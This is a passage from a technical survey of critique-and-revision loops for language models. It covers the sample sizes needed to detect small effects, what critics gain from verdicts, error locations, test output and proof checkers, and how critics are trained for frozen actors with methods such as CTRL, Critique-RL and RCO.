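| Right with full reports | 122 | 4 |
| Wrong with full reports | 3 | 71 |

Only the seven questions on which the conditions disagree help to tell them apart, and those split 4 to 3. If each condition were equally likely to be right when they disagree, a split at least this uneven would be certain, so McNemar's test gives a p-value of 1.00. The 95% interval for the difference in accuracy runs from −2.0 to +3.0 points, so 200 questions are too few to rule out a two-point effect in either direction.

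The number of questions needed, n, depends on the difference to detect, d, and the share of questions on which the two conditions disagree, q. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level, a standard approximation is

n = 7.84 × q / d²

With d = 0.02, this becomes n = 19,600 × q:

| Conditions disagree on | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 3.5% | about 690 |
| 5% | 980 |
| 10% | 1,960 |
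| 20% | 3,920 |

Su and Su found seven disagreements in 200 questions, or 3.5%, but that rate is too optimistic for planning an experiment. The program produced only 45 reports, so the reviser received the same prompt in both conditions on at least 155 questions. If all the disagreements came from the remaining questions, the rate there was at least 7 in 45, or 16%. An experiment that changes the feedback on every question should therefore use 2,000 to 4,000 questions. If each condition used separate questions, it would need more than 9,000 per condition at an accuracy of about 60%.

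Common benchmarks often have too few questions to reliably detect small differences between conditions. A two-point difference on MATH-500 can be reliably detected only if the two conditions differ in correctness on at most 2.6% of the questions. The limit is 6.7% for the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K and 21% for the 4,181 olympiad problems that Yang, Jiang and colleagues used. When Bilal and colleagues added critiques to their revision procedure, the 7B model's score on MATH-500 rose by 1.2 points, or six questions. That gain would be statistically significant only if the version without critiques had solved no question that the version with critiques missed.

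Estimating break rates also takes large samples. With Su and Su's filtered reports, revision broke none of the 124 right answers, but the 95% interval for the true break rate extends to 2.9%. At that rate, revision would lower accuracy by 1.8 points, almost as much as the effect the experiment is meant to detect.

Drawing several revisions of each first answer reduces the noise from random sampling. The researcher can then average the results for each question and resample the questions to get a confidence interval, as Mirzaei did. But extra revisions can't make up for having too few questions, because the benefit of a critique also varies between questions.

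## How much does it help if the critic has information the actor lacks?

A critic that reads only the question and the answer can add only better judgement. Many critics also get information the actor lacks, such as the result of running a program. Their critiques can help by passing on this information or by explaining what it means, and these two effects are easy to confuse.

The table lists the main kinds of information, with the bakery problem as the example:

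| Information | In the bakery problem | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| True verdict | 16 is wrong | Certainty about whether to revise |
| Error location | The mistake is in the second step | Which part of the working to keep |
| Test output | 16 bags of 3 plus 30 sold rolls makes 78 rolls, not 48 | How the answer fails when something checks it |
| Retrieved fact | Each bag holds 3 rolls, if the question left this out | Knowledge missing from the prompt and the weights |
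| Comment from a stronger model or a person | Subtract the 30 sold rolls before dividing | A diagnosis the actor failed to make |
| Proof checker's verdict | The step from 48 rolls to 16 bags doesn't follow | A guarantee that accepted steps are valid |

In principle, the retrieved fact is the only information the actor lacks and could not work out itself. A perfect reasoner could derive the rest from the question and the answer, so the value of that other information depends on how often a real actor fails to derive it.

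### A true verdict

True verdicts can help choose between finished answers, as well as decide when a loop should stop. In a competitive programming test in *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026), a model wrote eight programs per problem and used its own verdicts to choose one. Its accuracy was about 43% with one verdict and 48% with eight. At least one of the eight programs was right on about 54% of the problems, so true verdicts would have added another six points.

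The redrawing formula gives a rough estimate of how much a true verdict helps without advice. With t = 1 and f = 0, a single redraw raises accuracy by a0(1 − a0) if all questions are equally hard. That is 24 points for an actor that starts at 60%, and just under 5 for one that starts at 95%.

### The location of the error

In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested separately how well models find errors and how well they correct them. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that the model PaLM 2 had written for five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words alphabetically, and labelled the first wrong step in each, if there was one. On the four tasks that people labelled, the annotators agreed almost perfectly. GPT-4, the best of the five models tested, identified the first wrong step, or correctly reported that there was none,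 only 52.9% of the time.

To test correction, Tyen and colleagues kept the steps before the labelled mistake, had PaLM 2 write a different version of the wrong step, and let it continue from there. The control condition did the same from a randomly chosen location, much like a shuffled critique. Their results give these fix and break rates:

| Task | Fix rate, true location | Fix rate, random location | Break rate, true location | Break rate, random location |
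|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% | 15.6% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% | 13.3% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0.0% | 8.9% |
| Matching brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% | 15.9% |

The true labels show whether a solution contains a mistake as well as where it is, because "no mistake" is one of the possible labels. A random label could also be "no mistake", and then the wrong answer got no second attempt. Solutions to the shuffled-object puzzles average 5.4 steps, so if every label was equally likely, this happened to about 16% of the wrong answers. Correcting for it raises the fix rate with random labels from 20.4% to about 24%, still far below the 43.9% with true labels. Most of the difference therefore seems to come from knowing where the mistake is.

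The claim that models "can correct" their errors is generous, though. Even when told where the mistake was, PaLM 2 failed to fix more than half of the wrong answers on every task. It also lost some right answers, because a solution can reach the right answer despite a wrong step, and redoing that step can change the result. If an actor fixed and broke answers at the rates seen on the shuffled-object task, revision would lower its accuracy if it started above 87%. That threshold is imprecise because most tasks had only 45 right answers to begin with.

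Tyen and colleagues simulated critics that located errors with varying accuracy. They found that, on most tasks, the gains exceeded the losses once the critic was right about 60 to 70% of the time. None of the five models reached that accuracy overall.

A critic that has the correct solution may still fail to find the error the reviser needs to fix. In *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025), models struggled to locate the first wrong step in a student's work even when they could read a reference solution.

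### Test output and its interpretation

Before training their critic, Xie and colleagues measured how much test results help when the actor reads them directly and when a model first turns them into a critique. The actor was the same frozen model throughout, working on CodeContests. The last two columns are percentages of all problems:

| What the reviser reads | Accuracy | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
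|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | 7.88% | – | – |
| Self-critique without test output | 8.36% | 2.30% | 1.82% |
| Raw test output | 8.97% | 2.42% | 1.33% |
| Critique based on test output | 11.76% | 3.88% | 0.00% |

The result rises from 7.88% to 8.97% when the reviser gets the test output with no explanation, and to 11.76% when a model first reasons about the output from the same tests. This suggests that the information adds 1.09 points and its interpretation adds another 2.79.

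Both figures need some correction. The first includes any benefit the actor would have gained from revising its program without feedback, because no condition tested this.

The second includes the benefit of leaving working programs alone. With raw test output, the reviser broke some programs that had already passed. A rule that keeps every passing program would have prevented this without any critique, raising accuracy with raw output to 7.88 + 2.42 = 10.30%. That leaves 1.46 points for the interpretation, about half the original estimate.

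The percentages also represent small numbers of programs. They are consistent with five runs on 165 problems, or 825 attempts. If so, revising from raw output fixed 20 programs and broke 11, while revising from the critiques fixed 32 and broke none. The 1.46-point difference is 12 extra fixes.

Still, the two ingredients seem to work better together. Self-critique alone added 0.48 points and test output alone 1.09, but a critique based on test output added 3.88. The likely reason is that an error message shows that a program fails on a certain input without showing which idea in the program is wrong, while a critic with no test output may look for the fault in the wrong place. (The trained critic later did as well without running any tests.)

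### Repairing a program or writing a new one

A critique-and-revision loop that can run the tests should be compared with a baseline that can also run them. The obvious baseline is to write several programs and submit any that passes.

In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) compared repairing failed programs with writing new ones, using problems from the HumanEval and APPS benchmarks. If a program failed its tests, the model read the error message, explained the failure and wrote a repaired version. In the baseline, the model wrote the same total number of programs from scratch. Under both methods, a problem counted as solved if any program passed, so both had accurate pass/fail results. Repair could do better only through what the model learned from the failed program, the error message and the explanation.

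On 300 APPS problems, GPT-4's repairs helped most when it first wrote many different programs. Ten first programs with one repair each solved 1.05 times as many problems as 20 fresh programs, while two first programs with ten repairs each solved 0.97 times as many as 22 fresh ones. With GPT-4, repair solved at most 8% more problems than fresh sampling. GPT-3.5 gained only slightly, when it started with the largest numbers of programs.

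Olausson and colleagues suggest that repair and fresh sampling are hard to distinguish because both succeed more often on easier problems. Counting only programs also favours repair, because it leaves out the explanations. When they counted all generated tokens instead, the overall trends stayed the same.

Three years later, results from newer models are still inconclusive. *AlgoVeri* (2026) tests whether models can write classical algorithms with proofs of correctness that a verifier accepts. For GPT-OSS-120B, chains of up to 15 repairs did not significantly beat independent sampling with the same total number of generations, and often did worse. A Gemini model kept improving with more repairs in two of the verification languages. This shows that it can use the verifier's messages, but not that repair works better than drawing the same number of independent samples.

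### Retrieved facts and other tools

A critic can also search the web or use other tools before it comments, as Gou and colleagues proposed in 2023 with CRITIC. Retrieval is the clearest case of information that the actor lacks. However, a retrieved fact could usually go into the first prompt without any loop, so a fair baseline gives the actor the same documents before it answers. If the loop still does better, the critic probably helped by identifying which fact the answer needed.

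*VERITAS* (2026) found that retrieval made little difference in a system of several agents that search for formal proofs. Removing the retrieval agent changed the number of proved theorems by at most two with either of the two models tested. The other agents offered alternative routes to a proof, so retrieval might still help in a simpler system. The result may also not apply to critics, because the retrieval agent supplied information to a prover.

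Removing a visual critic had a clearer effect in *VETR* (2026), which describes a system for writing graphics code. Without the critic, two error measures rose by 6.6% and 28.2% on the same 280 tasks. But removing a critic also removes the computation it uses and the revisions it prompts, so this kind of ablation can't isolate the effect of its comments.

### Comments from a stronger model or a person

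Olausson and colleagues tested whether poor feedback was limiting self-repair by replacing the weaker models' explanations with those of stronger models. Code Llama received explanations from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and GPT-3.5 received them from GPT-4. Every pairing they tested beat both self-repair and fresh sampling, regardless of the number of programs.

This is good evidence that the comments matter, since the model writing the programs stayed the same. It is weaker evidence that having GPT-4 comment on Code Llama's programs is worthwhile, because GPT-4 costs more per call and could have written the program itself.

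Their experiment with people comes closer to a controlled test of critique content. Sixteen participants commented on 40 programs by GPT-4 that had failed their tests, with two people commenting on each program. GPT-4 then wrote 25 repairs for each comment, and another 25 for each of two comments of its own. These are the shares of repairs that passed:

| Difficulty | GPT-4's comments | Human comments |
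|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 42.6% | 62.2% |
| Interview | 19.3% | 45.7% |
| Competition | 3.7% | 14.7% |
| All | 33.3% | 52.6% |

The programs and the reviser were the same in both conditions, so the 19-point difference comes from the comments. Copying code from the comments is unlikely to explain it, because only 2 of the 80 human comments contained code or pseudocode.

Accuracy may explain most of the difference in repair success between GPT-4's comments and the human participants' comments. Olausson and colleagues judged 32 of GPT-4's 80 comments to be clearly inaccurate, compared with 7 of the 80 human ones. If an inaccurate comment never led to a successful repair, the success rate for the remaining comments would be 33.3/0.60 = 55.5% for GPT-4 and 52.6/0.9125 = 57.6% for the participants.

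That assumption is too strong, since GPT-4 can sometimes repair a program despite a bad comment, and its inaccurate comments were probably more common on the harder programs. The human comments also proposed large changes somewhat more often (23 times, compared with 18 for GPT-4). But the calculation shows that the participants could have done better just by identifying the fault correctly more often, without explaining it better. With only 40 programs, the size of their advantage is also uncertain.

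### A proof checker's verdict

A proof checker such as Lean or Coq accepts a proof written in a formal language only if every step follows from the rules of logic. Its verdict on the formal proof is therefore more reliable than any language model's, although someone still has to check that the formal statement expresses the intended problem. When the checker rejects a proof, it usually gives an error message and may also show what remains to be proved.

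*VERITAS* measures the effect of Lean's feedback separately from the effect of its verdicts. In one ablation, Lean still checked proofs, but the agent that proposes proof steps could no longer see the rejected attempts or their errors. The system then proved four fewer theorems with Claude Haiku 5.5 and five fewer with GPT-6 Luna. The complete system proved a little over 200 theorems with each model, so this feedback accounted for only about 2% of the proofs.

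That may understate the messages' importance, because the search in which they matter produced only 37 of the proofs with Haiku and 53 with Luna. The messages account for roughly a tenth of those. Continuing the search from steps that Lean had already confirmed helped more, adding 8 theorems with Haiku and 13 with Luna in the rounds after the first. The checker seems to help mainly by establishing which partial proofs are safe to build on.

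In *VeriLogic* (2026), translating 1,700 logical reasoning questions into a formal language raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy from 80.70% to 90.00%, and revising with feedback from Lean raised it further to 92.64%. The translation helped more than three times as much as the revisions did. After reinforcement learning, the same kind of revision added 2.86 points. Both revision gains include the benefit of the extra attempts.

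Because a checker never accepts an invalid proof, a system can also keep trying until its budget runs out. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) describes Aria, in which one agent writes a proof in Coq and another, the Fixer, repairs it using the latest error message and the goal still to be proved. Aria proved all 4,257 lemmas in the core modules of Iris, a framework for verifying programs, in about 16 days. Because Aria proved every lemma, we can't tell from this result whether the Fixer needed the messages or only enough attempts.

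### Proofs that a language model verifies

Many systems write proofs in ordinary mathematical language, which a formal checker can't read, so a language model has to act as the verifier. Aarhus University describes these informal systems as one of two main lines of research, alongside formal ones such as Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus. The verifier in an informal system often has no information that the prover lacks, and the loop is then a form of self-critique, even when the two roles have different names.

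*Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) describes one such loop for olympiad problems. Shao, Luo and colleagues trained a model to write proofs and find faults in them (*DeepSeekMath-V2*, 2025). *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) introduces Google DeepMind's Aletheia, an agent for research problems. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports the agent's results on ten questions that had come up in mathematicians' own work.

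| System | Do prover and verifier share weights? | Attempts per problem | Problems solved | Verifier's effect isolated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and Yang's pipeline | Yes | Several runs, number not given | 5 of 6 at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) | No |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | Yes, in the final system | 64 first proofs, then up to 16 rounds of revision | 5 of 6 at the 2025 IMO | No |
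| Aletheia on FirstProof | Apparently, with one base model per version | 2 runs, one for each version | 6 of 10 | No |

All three results show that the complete system works, but they leave the critic's share of the success unknown.

Huang and Yang's pipeline has the model write a solution, improve it, and then revise it in response to reports from a verifier. The pipeline accepts a solution only after five clean reports in a row. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5 each solved five of the six problems this way. In a separate evaluation, in which each model wrote 32 solutions and chose one for human grading, they scored 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1% respectively.

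The difference may isolate "the contribution of our pipeline", as Huang and Yang write, but it doesn't isolate the contribution of the verifier. Gemini almost always used up its limit of 32,768 thinking tokens on the first draft, which was too few for a typical IMO problem. The next step gave it more tokens to continue, and Huang and Yang consistently saw better solutions before the verifier had written anything. Choosing among 32 unfinished solutions is therefore a weak baseline. A better one would let the model continue its work with the same total number of thinking tokens as the pipeline, but without the verifier's reports.

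They did not measure the verifier's accuracy, although they observed that it seldom missed a critical error. Requiring five clean reports makes the final verdict stricter. If a verifier passes a flawed proof 20% of the time, the chance of five passes in a row is only 0.03%, provided its mistakes are independent. They may well not be, because a model that accepts a false step once is likely to accept it again. The rule also rejects more sound proofs. A sound proof that passes each check 90% of the time would pass all five only 59% of the time if the checks were independent.

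The DeepSeekMath-V2 verifier gets its outside information from training. Mathematicians scored proofs, and the verifier learned to predict their scores and describe the faults. Shao and colleagues then trained the prover to assess its own proofs in the same way. Before that training, the prover tended to rate its proofs as correct even when the verifier easily found flaws in them.

For the hardest problems, the system keeps the 64 highest-scoring proofs and pairs each with eight of the verifier's analyses. The system writes one revised proof from each pair, or 512 per round and up to 8,192 over 16 rounds. The search stops when a proof passes all 64 of its checks. Shao and colleagues did not compare this method with using the same verifier to rank thousands of independent proofs. That comparison would show whether the written analyses help or whether accurate scoring of finished proofs is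 enough.

The clearest evidence about Aletheia's verifier comes from its mistakes. The two versions of Aletheia submitted 12 solutions in total. Most of the experts consulted accepted nine of these, though they disagreed about one of the nine. A final check by Gemini 3 Deep Think had already rejected a thirteenth solution. That check also marked a solution to the seventh problem as fixable and revised it, but the experts still found it critically flawed.

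Aletheia gave no solution to the other four problems. Feng and colleagues regard this as an important feature because human experts have little time to check wrong proofs. A verifier can therefore be useful even if its comments never lead to a successful revision.

Later systems break the work into smaller claims. In Danus, for example, parallel workers share a collection of facts, and a separate language-model verifier reviews each one. *Turing Agent* (2026) points out that such a review differs from a formal proof check. If the verifier accepts a false claim, every worker that relies on it can repeat the error.

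Another option is to test a claim before trying to prove it. In *At the Limits of Computability* (2026), a system proposes rules for how simple computing machines behave and runs each rule as a program. Only rules that correctly predict every recorded step go on to a loop in which the same language model writes and criticises a proof. The model may still approve a faulty proof, but the outside test has already removed many of the false claims it might have accepted.

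## How is a critic trained while the actor stays frozen?

Training is another way to give a critic information that the actor lacks. A critic trained on thousands of problems with known answers may apply some of what it learned to a new problem without an answer key. But critiques have no answer key. A program can check that 6 is the right number of bags, but not that "the division wrongly includes the sold rolls" is good advice. Researchers therefore usually test the advice indirectly. A frozen actor reads the critique and revises its answer, and the critic receives a reward if the revision is right.

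### Early versions

RL4F and Retroformer already trained a critic for a frozen actor in 2023. RL4F's critic first learned to imitate critiques written by people or programs, and was then trained by reinforcement learning based on how well GPT-3 revised its answers. Retroformer used reinforcement learning to train a model to write the kind of lesson that Reflexion passes from one attempt to the next.

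In *Enhancing LLM Reasoning via Critique Models with Test-Time and Training-Time Supervision*, Xi, Yang and colleagues (2024) used the actor's revisions only to select training examples. GPT-4o wrote critiques of maths solutions, often with access to a correct solution or the location of the error. The actor then revised each solution ten times, and the researchers kept a critique only if more than 30% of the revisions were correct.

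Repeating the revision makes a useless critique less likely to pass by luck. If the actor would repair an answer 10% of the time regardless of the critique, a useless critique would pass this filter about 1% of the time, compared with 65% if one successful revision in ten were enough.

An 8-billion-parameter critic fine-tuned on the resulting 76,321 critiques raised the accuracy of a Llama3-8B actor from 54.8% to 63.3% on GSM8K and from 17.2% to 24.3% on MATH. However, this critic learned by imitating GPT-4o, a much stronger model than the actor.

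### CTRL: critiques from test results

CTRL, the method of Xie and colleagues, trains a critic without a stronger model. The critic starts as a copy of the actor, Qwen2.5-Coder, and learns from 18,820 programming problems that come with tests.

The model first writes critiques with the help of hints, which are based on the results of running each program in a sandbox. If a program passes every test, the hint is to give brief, positive feedback. If it fails them all, the hint is to ask for a fresh start. If it passes only some, the hint includes a failing input with the expected and actual outputs. If it crashes, the hint includes the faulty code and the error. Xie and colleagues discard any critique that mentions its hint, then fine-tune the model to write the remaining critiques without hints, so the critic has to learn to infer the test results from the code.

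The critic is then trained with reinforcement learning to maximize the earlier sum over critiques, which is the chance that the revision is right, averaged over problems and first programs.

Xie and colleagues first tried PPO, a common algorithm that relies on a value function, the classical kind of critic. The value function had to predict from a partly written critique whether the revision would succeed, and its estimates were unstable. They switched to group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which does without a value function and instead compares several critiques of the same answer:

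A = (R − mean) / standard deviation

R is 1 if the revision passes its tests and 0 if it fails. The mean and standard deviation are computed over the rewards in the group. A is the advantage. Training makes critiques with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Other terms in the objective limit the size of each update and keep the critic close to its starting point.

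Suppose the critic writes four critiques of the bakery answer, 16. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43:

| Critique | Revised answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The division includes the 30 sold rolls | 6 | 1 | +1.73 |
| The multiplication is wrong | 16 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Check the units | 16 | 0 | −0.58 |
| The answer is correct | 16 | 0 | −0.58 |

If the actor had also happened to find 6 after "check the units", that vague critique would have had the same advantage as the pointed one, +1, and the other two critiques would have had −1. Such accidents matter less over many updates. With the repair rates from the earlier example, 80% after a pointed critique and 30% after a vague one, the pointed critique gets the higher reward in 56% of comparisons, the vague one does in only 6%, and the rest are ties.

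When every critique in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the critic learns nothing from that answer. This is common on hard problems. CTRL uses groups of eight, so if each critique had a 5% chance of leading to a repair, about two thirds of the groups would contain no successful critique.

### What reinforcement learning added

Xie and colleagues tested the critic on CodeContests before and after reinforcement learning. The last two columns below are estimates from their F1 scores, with the apparently switched labels put right as before:

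| Critic | Final accuracy | Fix rate | Break rate | Wrong programs flagged | Right programs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 8.36% | 2.5% | 23.1% | 81% | 34% |
| After learning from hints | 8.36% | 3.8% | 38.5% | 96% | 63% |
| After reinforcement learning | 11.76% | 5.1% | 10.8% | 90% | 37% |

Learning from hints made the critic more likely to report errors. The actor then repaired more incorrect programs but also broke more correct ones, and accuracy was exactly the same as with the untrained critic. Reinforcement learning then removed many of the critic's false alarms.

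Reinforcement learning seems to have changed the critic's advice as well as its verdicts. Assuming the actor alters only the programs that the critic flags, it broke about 61% of wrongly flagged programs before reinforcement learning and 29% afterwards. It repaired 4.0% of correctly flagged programs before and 5.7% afterwards. These figures are better evidence of a change in the advice than the overall gain is, since accurate verdicts alone might have produced that gain. But the breakage estimates are based on only about 65 correct programs across five runs.

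The actor also made larger revisions with the trained critic. The average similarity between the old and new programs, where 1 means identical code, was 0.48 under self-critique and 0.31 with the trained critic. Some of the critic's success may therefore come from getting the actor to start again, which was also the advice in one of the hints.

### Transfer to a stronger actor

A critic could learn phrases that happen to work on one particular actor. Xie and colleagues checked this by giving the critic to GPT-4o, which had played no part in its training. These are the accuracies with GPT-4o as the actor:

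| Critic | CodeContests | LiveCodeBench | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.61% | 32.32% | 77.67% |
| Untrained Qwen2.5-Coder, one round | 20.24% | 35.36% | 76.67% |
| GPT-4o itself, one round | 20.97% | 34.82% | 77.41% |
| Trained critic, one round | 23.03% | 33.39% | 77.83% |
| Trained critic, five rounds | 25.45% | 34.11% | 77.94% |

On CodeContests, the critic helped an actor that solves well over twice as many problems as the actor it was trained with, so at least some of what it learned applies beyond that first actor. The gain from one round was only about four more problems solved per run of 165. Scores on MBPP+ hardly changed.

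On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, the critic helped GPT-4o less after training than before. The difference is about two points, which could be noise, but it shows that a gain on one benchmark doesn't establish that the critic is better in general.

### Critics that are too cautious or too eager

CTRL's reward looks like the ideal one, since it measures exactly what the loop is for. But Xi, Huang and colleagues found that it can produce a poor critic. In preliminary experiments for Critique-RL, they trained a 3B critic on GSM8K with three rewards that depend only on whether the actor's two answers are right:

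| First answer | Revision | Revision is right | Change in correctness | Extra weight on repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Right | Wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Either of the first two rewards produced the overly conservative critic described earlier, and giving repairs extra weight produced the overly aggressive one.

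It makes sense that the first two rewards gave similar results. For any given first answer, they differ only by a constant, so a method that compares critiques of the same answer learns the same thing from both.

The third reward penalises false alarms only lightly. Suppose the actor repairs 30% of the wrong answers that a critic flags and breaks 30% of the right ones. To maximise accuracy, the critic should flag an answer only if it is more likely to be wrong than right. Under the third reward, flagging increases the expected reward even when the critic is 80% sure that the answer is right, because the penalty for breaking a right answer is only a fifth of the reward for a repair.

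The conservative critic is harder to explain, because its reward is the accuracy that the researchers want to raise, so the trouble must lie in how the critic learns. Xi, Huang and colleagues observed that each reward improved the critic's verdicts on one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worsened them on the other. One plausible reason is that approving answers is much easier to learn than writing critiques that lead to repairs. Their actor started at 66% on GSM8K, so a critic that can't tell right answers from wrong ones does best to approve everything, unless the actor's fix rate is at least about twice its break rate.

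### Training the verdict before the advice

Critique-RL therefore teaches the critic the two skills separately, using a frozen actor that has already been tuned to follow critiques. The critic also starts with supervised fine-tuning on critiques from a model of the same family and size.

In the verdict stage, the critic earns

r_dis = 1 if its verdict matches the answer key, and 0 otherwise

The actor doesn't have to revise anything. In the revision stage, the reward becomes

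r_refine + β1 × r_dis

where r_refine is 1 if the revised answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A penalty with weight β2 keeps the critic close to its state at the end of the verdict stage.

With β1 = 0.2, a critic that flags the bakery answer of 16 as wrong gets a reward of 1.2 if the actor then answers 6, and 0.2 if the actor fails. A critic that approves 16 gets no reward unless the actor corrects the mistake anyway. The paper gives β1 as 0.2 in one place and 0.9 in another, so the verdict's actual weight is unclear.

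For Qwen2.5-7B as both actor and critic, the accuracies after one revision were:

| Critic | MATH | GSM8K | AQuA | Right verdicts on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.74% | 75.66% | 63.39% | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 51.84% | 78.77% | 59.45% | 67.59% |
| Retroformer's method | 52.34% | 80.82% | 63.39% | 68.03% |
| CTRL's method | 53.86% | 81.35% | 64.96% | 71.42% |
| Critique-RL | 58.40% | 87.72% | 65.75% | 85.20% |

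Comparing the last row with supervised fine-tuning is the fairest way to measure the effect of reinforcement learning, because both use the same actor and loop. The difference is 6.6 points on MATH and 9.0 on GSM8K. The total gains of 12.7 and 12.1 points also include the benefit of a second pass, which Xi, Huang and colleagues did not measure with a no-critique control. On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions, the total gain is only six questions out of 254.

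The critic's 85.2% accuracy shows that it can tell correct answers from wrong ones. The actor initially gets 54% of MATH questions wrong, so a critic that rejected every answer would be only 54% accurate.

Ablations with the 3B models show what each part of the training contributes:

| Training | MATH accuracy | Right verdicts on MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 44.2% | 66.5% |
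| Verdict stage only | 45.9% | 78.7% |
| Revision stage only | 47.6% | 79.7% |
| Both, but the revision stage ignores verdicts | 47.3% | 77.7% |
| Both | 48.6% | 82.8% |

Twelve more correct verdicts per hundred answers raised the actor's accuracy by only 1.7 points. The revision stage added another 2.7 points while improving the verdicts much less, so it probably improved the advice too. The differences between the last three rows are modest. The revision stage alone provides most of the benefit, as long as its reward includes the verdict.

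In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern on the 2025 AIME competition. Their Qwen2.5-14B actor scored 14.4% alone and 15.0% with a critic trained only with supervised fine-tuning. Rewarding the critic for correct verdicts raised the score to 18.5%, and adding a reward for successful revisions raised it to 21.2%. The last step also gave the critic more training, so the new reward may not explain the whole gain. With a reasoning model in both roles, adding the revision reward step raised the score by 1.2 points on the 2025 problems and lowered it by 0.7 on those from 2024.

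Tang and colleagues also report that supervised fine-tuning raised the accuracy of the critic's verdicts from 51.8% to 80.6% but barely helped the actor. They conclude that the critic reached good verdicts through superficial reasoning. A simpler explanation may be that the critic rejected most answers. If 14.4% of the answers were right, rejecting all of them would give 85.6% accuracy, so 80.6% need not reflect any ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

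Another way to balance caution and eagerness is to weight each outcome separately. *ReCrit* (2026) gives the largest reward for repairing a wrong answer and a small one for keeping a right answer. It gives the largest penalty for breaking a right answer and a small one for leaving a wrong answer wrong. The heavy penalty for breaking right answers distinguishes this scheme from the reward with extra weight on repairs.

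### Rewards without an answer key

For essays and conversations, a judge model can decide whether the revision is better than the first draft. Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, call the resulting reward critique utility:

CU(c) = P(the judge prefers y1 to y0)

The RCO method estimates a critique's utility from five revisions. A judge model compares each revision with the first draft twice, once in each order, because judge models tend to favour one position. A win for the revision counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Seven wins, two ties and one loss average to a utility of 0.8.

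RCO then trains the critic on four critiques of each draft. It aims for new probabilities in which

p_new(c) is proportional to p_old(c) × exp(CU(c) / β)

A smaller β makes the critic favour useful critiques more strongly. If β were 0.5, the ratio of the probability of a critique with a utility of 0.8 to that of one with a utility of 0.4 would increase by a factor of 2.2.

Yu and colleagues compared RCO with asking the same judge which of two critiques looked better and training on that preference. They also had the actors revise without any critique, which provides the control missing from Critique-RL. The critic below is LLaMA-3-8B, and the actors are five Llama models:

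| Condition | MATH | GSM8K | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 17.1% | 42.1% | 35.8% |
| Revision without a critique | 22.9% | 54.4% | 37.2% |
| Untrained critic | 25.4% | 58.1% | 39.3% |
| Critic trained on preferred critiques | 21.9% | 60.8% | 39.0% |
| Critic trained with RCO | 32.3% | 71.0% | 41.1% |

On GSM8K, a second pass without a critique accounts for 12.3 of the 28.9 points gained. Training the critic with RCO adds another 12.9 over the untrained critic. Rewarding critiques for looking good to a judge helped far less, and it lowered accuracy on MATH.

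Human readers can misjudge critiques in the same way. When people compared RCO's critiques with those of an untrained 70B model, they preferred RCO's in 66% of cases and the larger model's in 15.5%. They preferred RCO's critiques over those of the critic trained on preferred critiques by only 38% to 29.5%. Yet RCO led by roughly 20 points in revision quality in both comparisons.

The critic might simply be solving the problems and passing on its solutions, since the 71.0% on GSM8K equals the score that Yang, Zhang and colleagues measured for Llama3-8B answering the questions alone. But copying can't easily explain the results with LLaMA-2-7B as the critic. It raised accuracy to 64.3%, yet it probably can't solve nearly that many problems itself, because it is the smallest of the five actors, which average 42.1%.

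### Spending the same data on the actor

All these critics except RCO's learned from answer keys or tests, directly or through the selection of examples. Training the critic adds information to the system that the actor alone never received. Because the actor is frozen, researchers can attribute the gain to the critic's training, but they can't conclude that training a critic was the best use of the data without also training the actor on the same problems.

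*Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues, 2026) describes Caddie, a method for training a critic to advise a frozen agent that searches for evidence in several steps. Caddie stops the agent partway through a task, has the critic write several pieces of advice, and lets the agent continue after each. The critic is rewarded only if the agent succeeds in the end, and is penalized for bad formatting. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining several facts, an untrained critic raised the agent's success rate from 21.6% to 23.3%, and a trained one raised it to 46.9%.

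The table compares this result with two from the maths experiments. In the last column, the actor has learned either to give one answer or to answer and then correct itself:

| Task and actor | Actor alone | Frozen actor with trained critic | Trained actor without a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue, Qwen3-4B | 21.6% | 46.9% | 49.7% (no revision) |
| MATH, Qwen2.5-7B | 45.7% | 58.4% | 49.8% (no revision), 56.5% (self-correction) |
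| GSM8K, Llama3-8B | 54.8% | 63.3% | 60.1% (self-correction) |
| MATH, Llama3-8B | 17.2% | 24.3% | 24.2% (self-correction) |

Critique-RL, in the second row, leads a trained actor by 8.6 points when the actor gives only one answer. The lead shrinks to 1.9 points when the actor learns to correct itself from the same reasoning, critique and revision data, using a method called SCoRe. Critique-RL also runs a second 7B model, which SCoRe doesn't need.

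The Llama results come from Xi, Yang and colleagues, who removed the critiques from their revision data and fine-tuned the actor on the rest. On MATH, this did as well as adding the critic. The critic was more useful when the system answered each question five times and took a vote, leading 30.7% to 26.1%.

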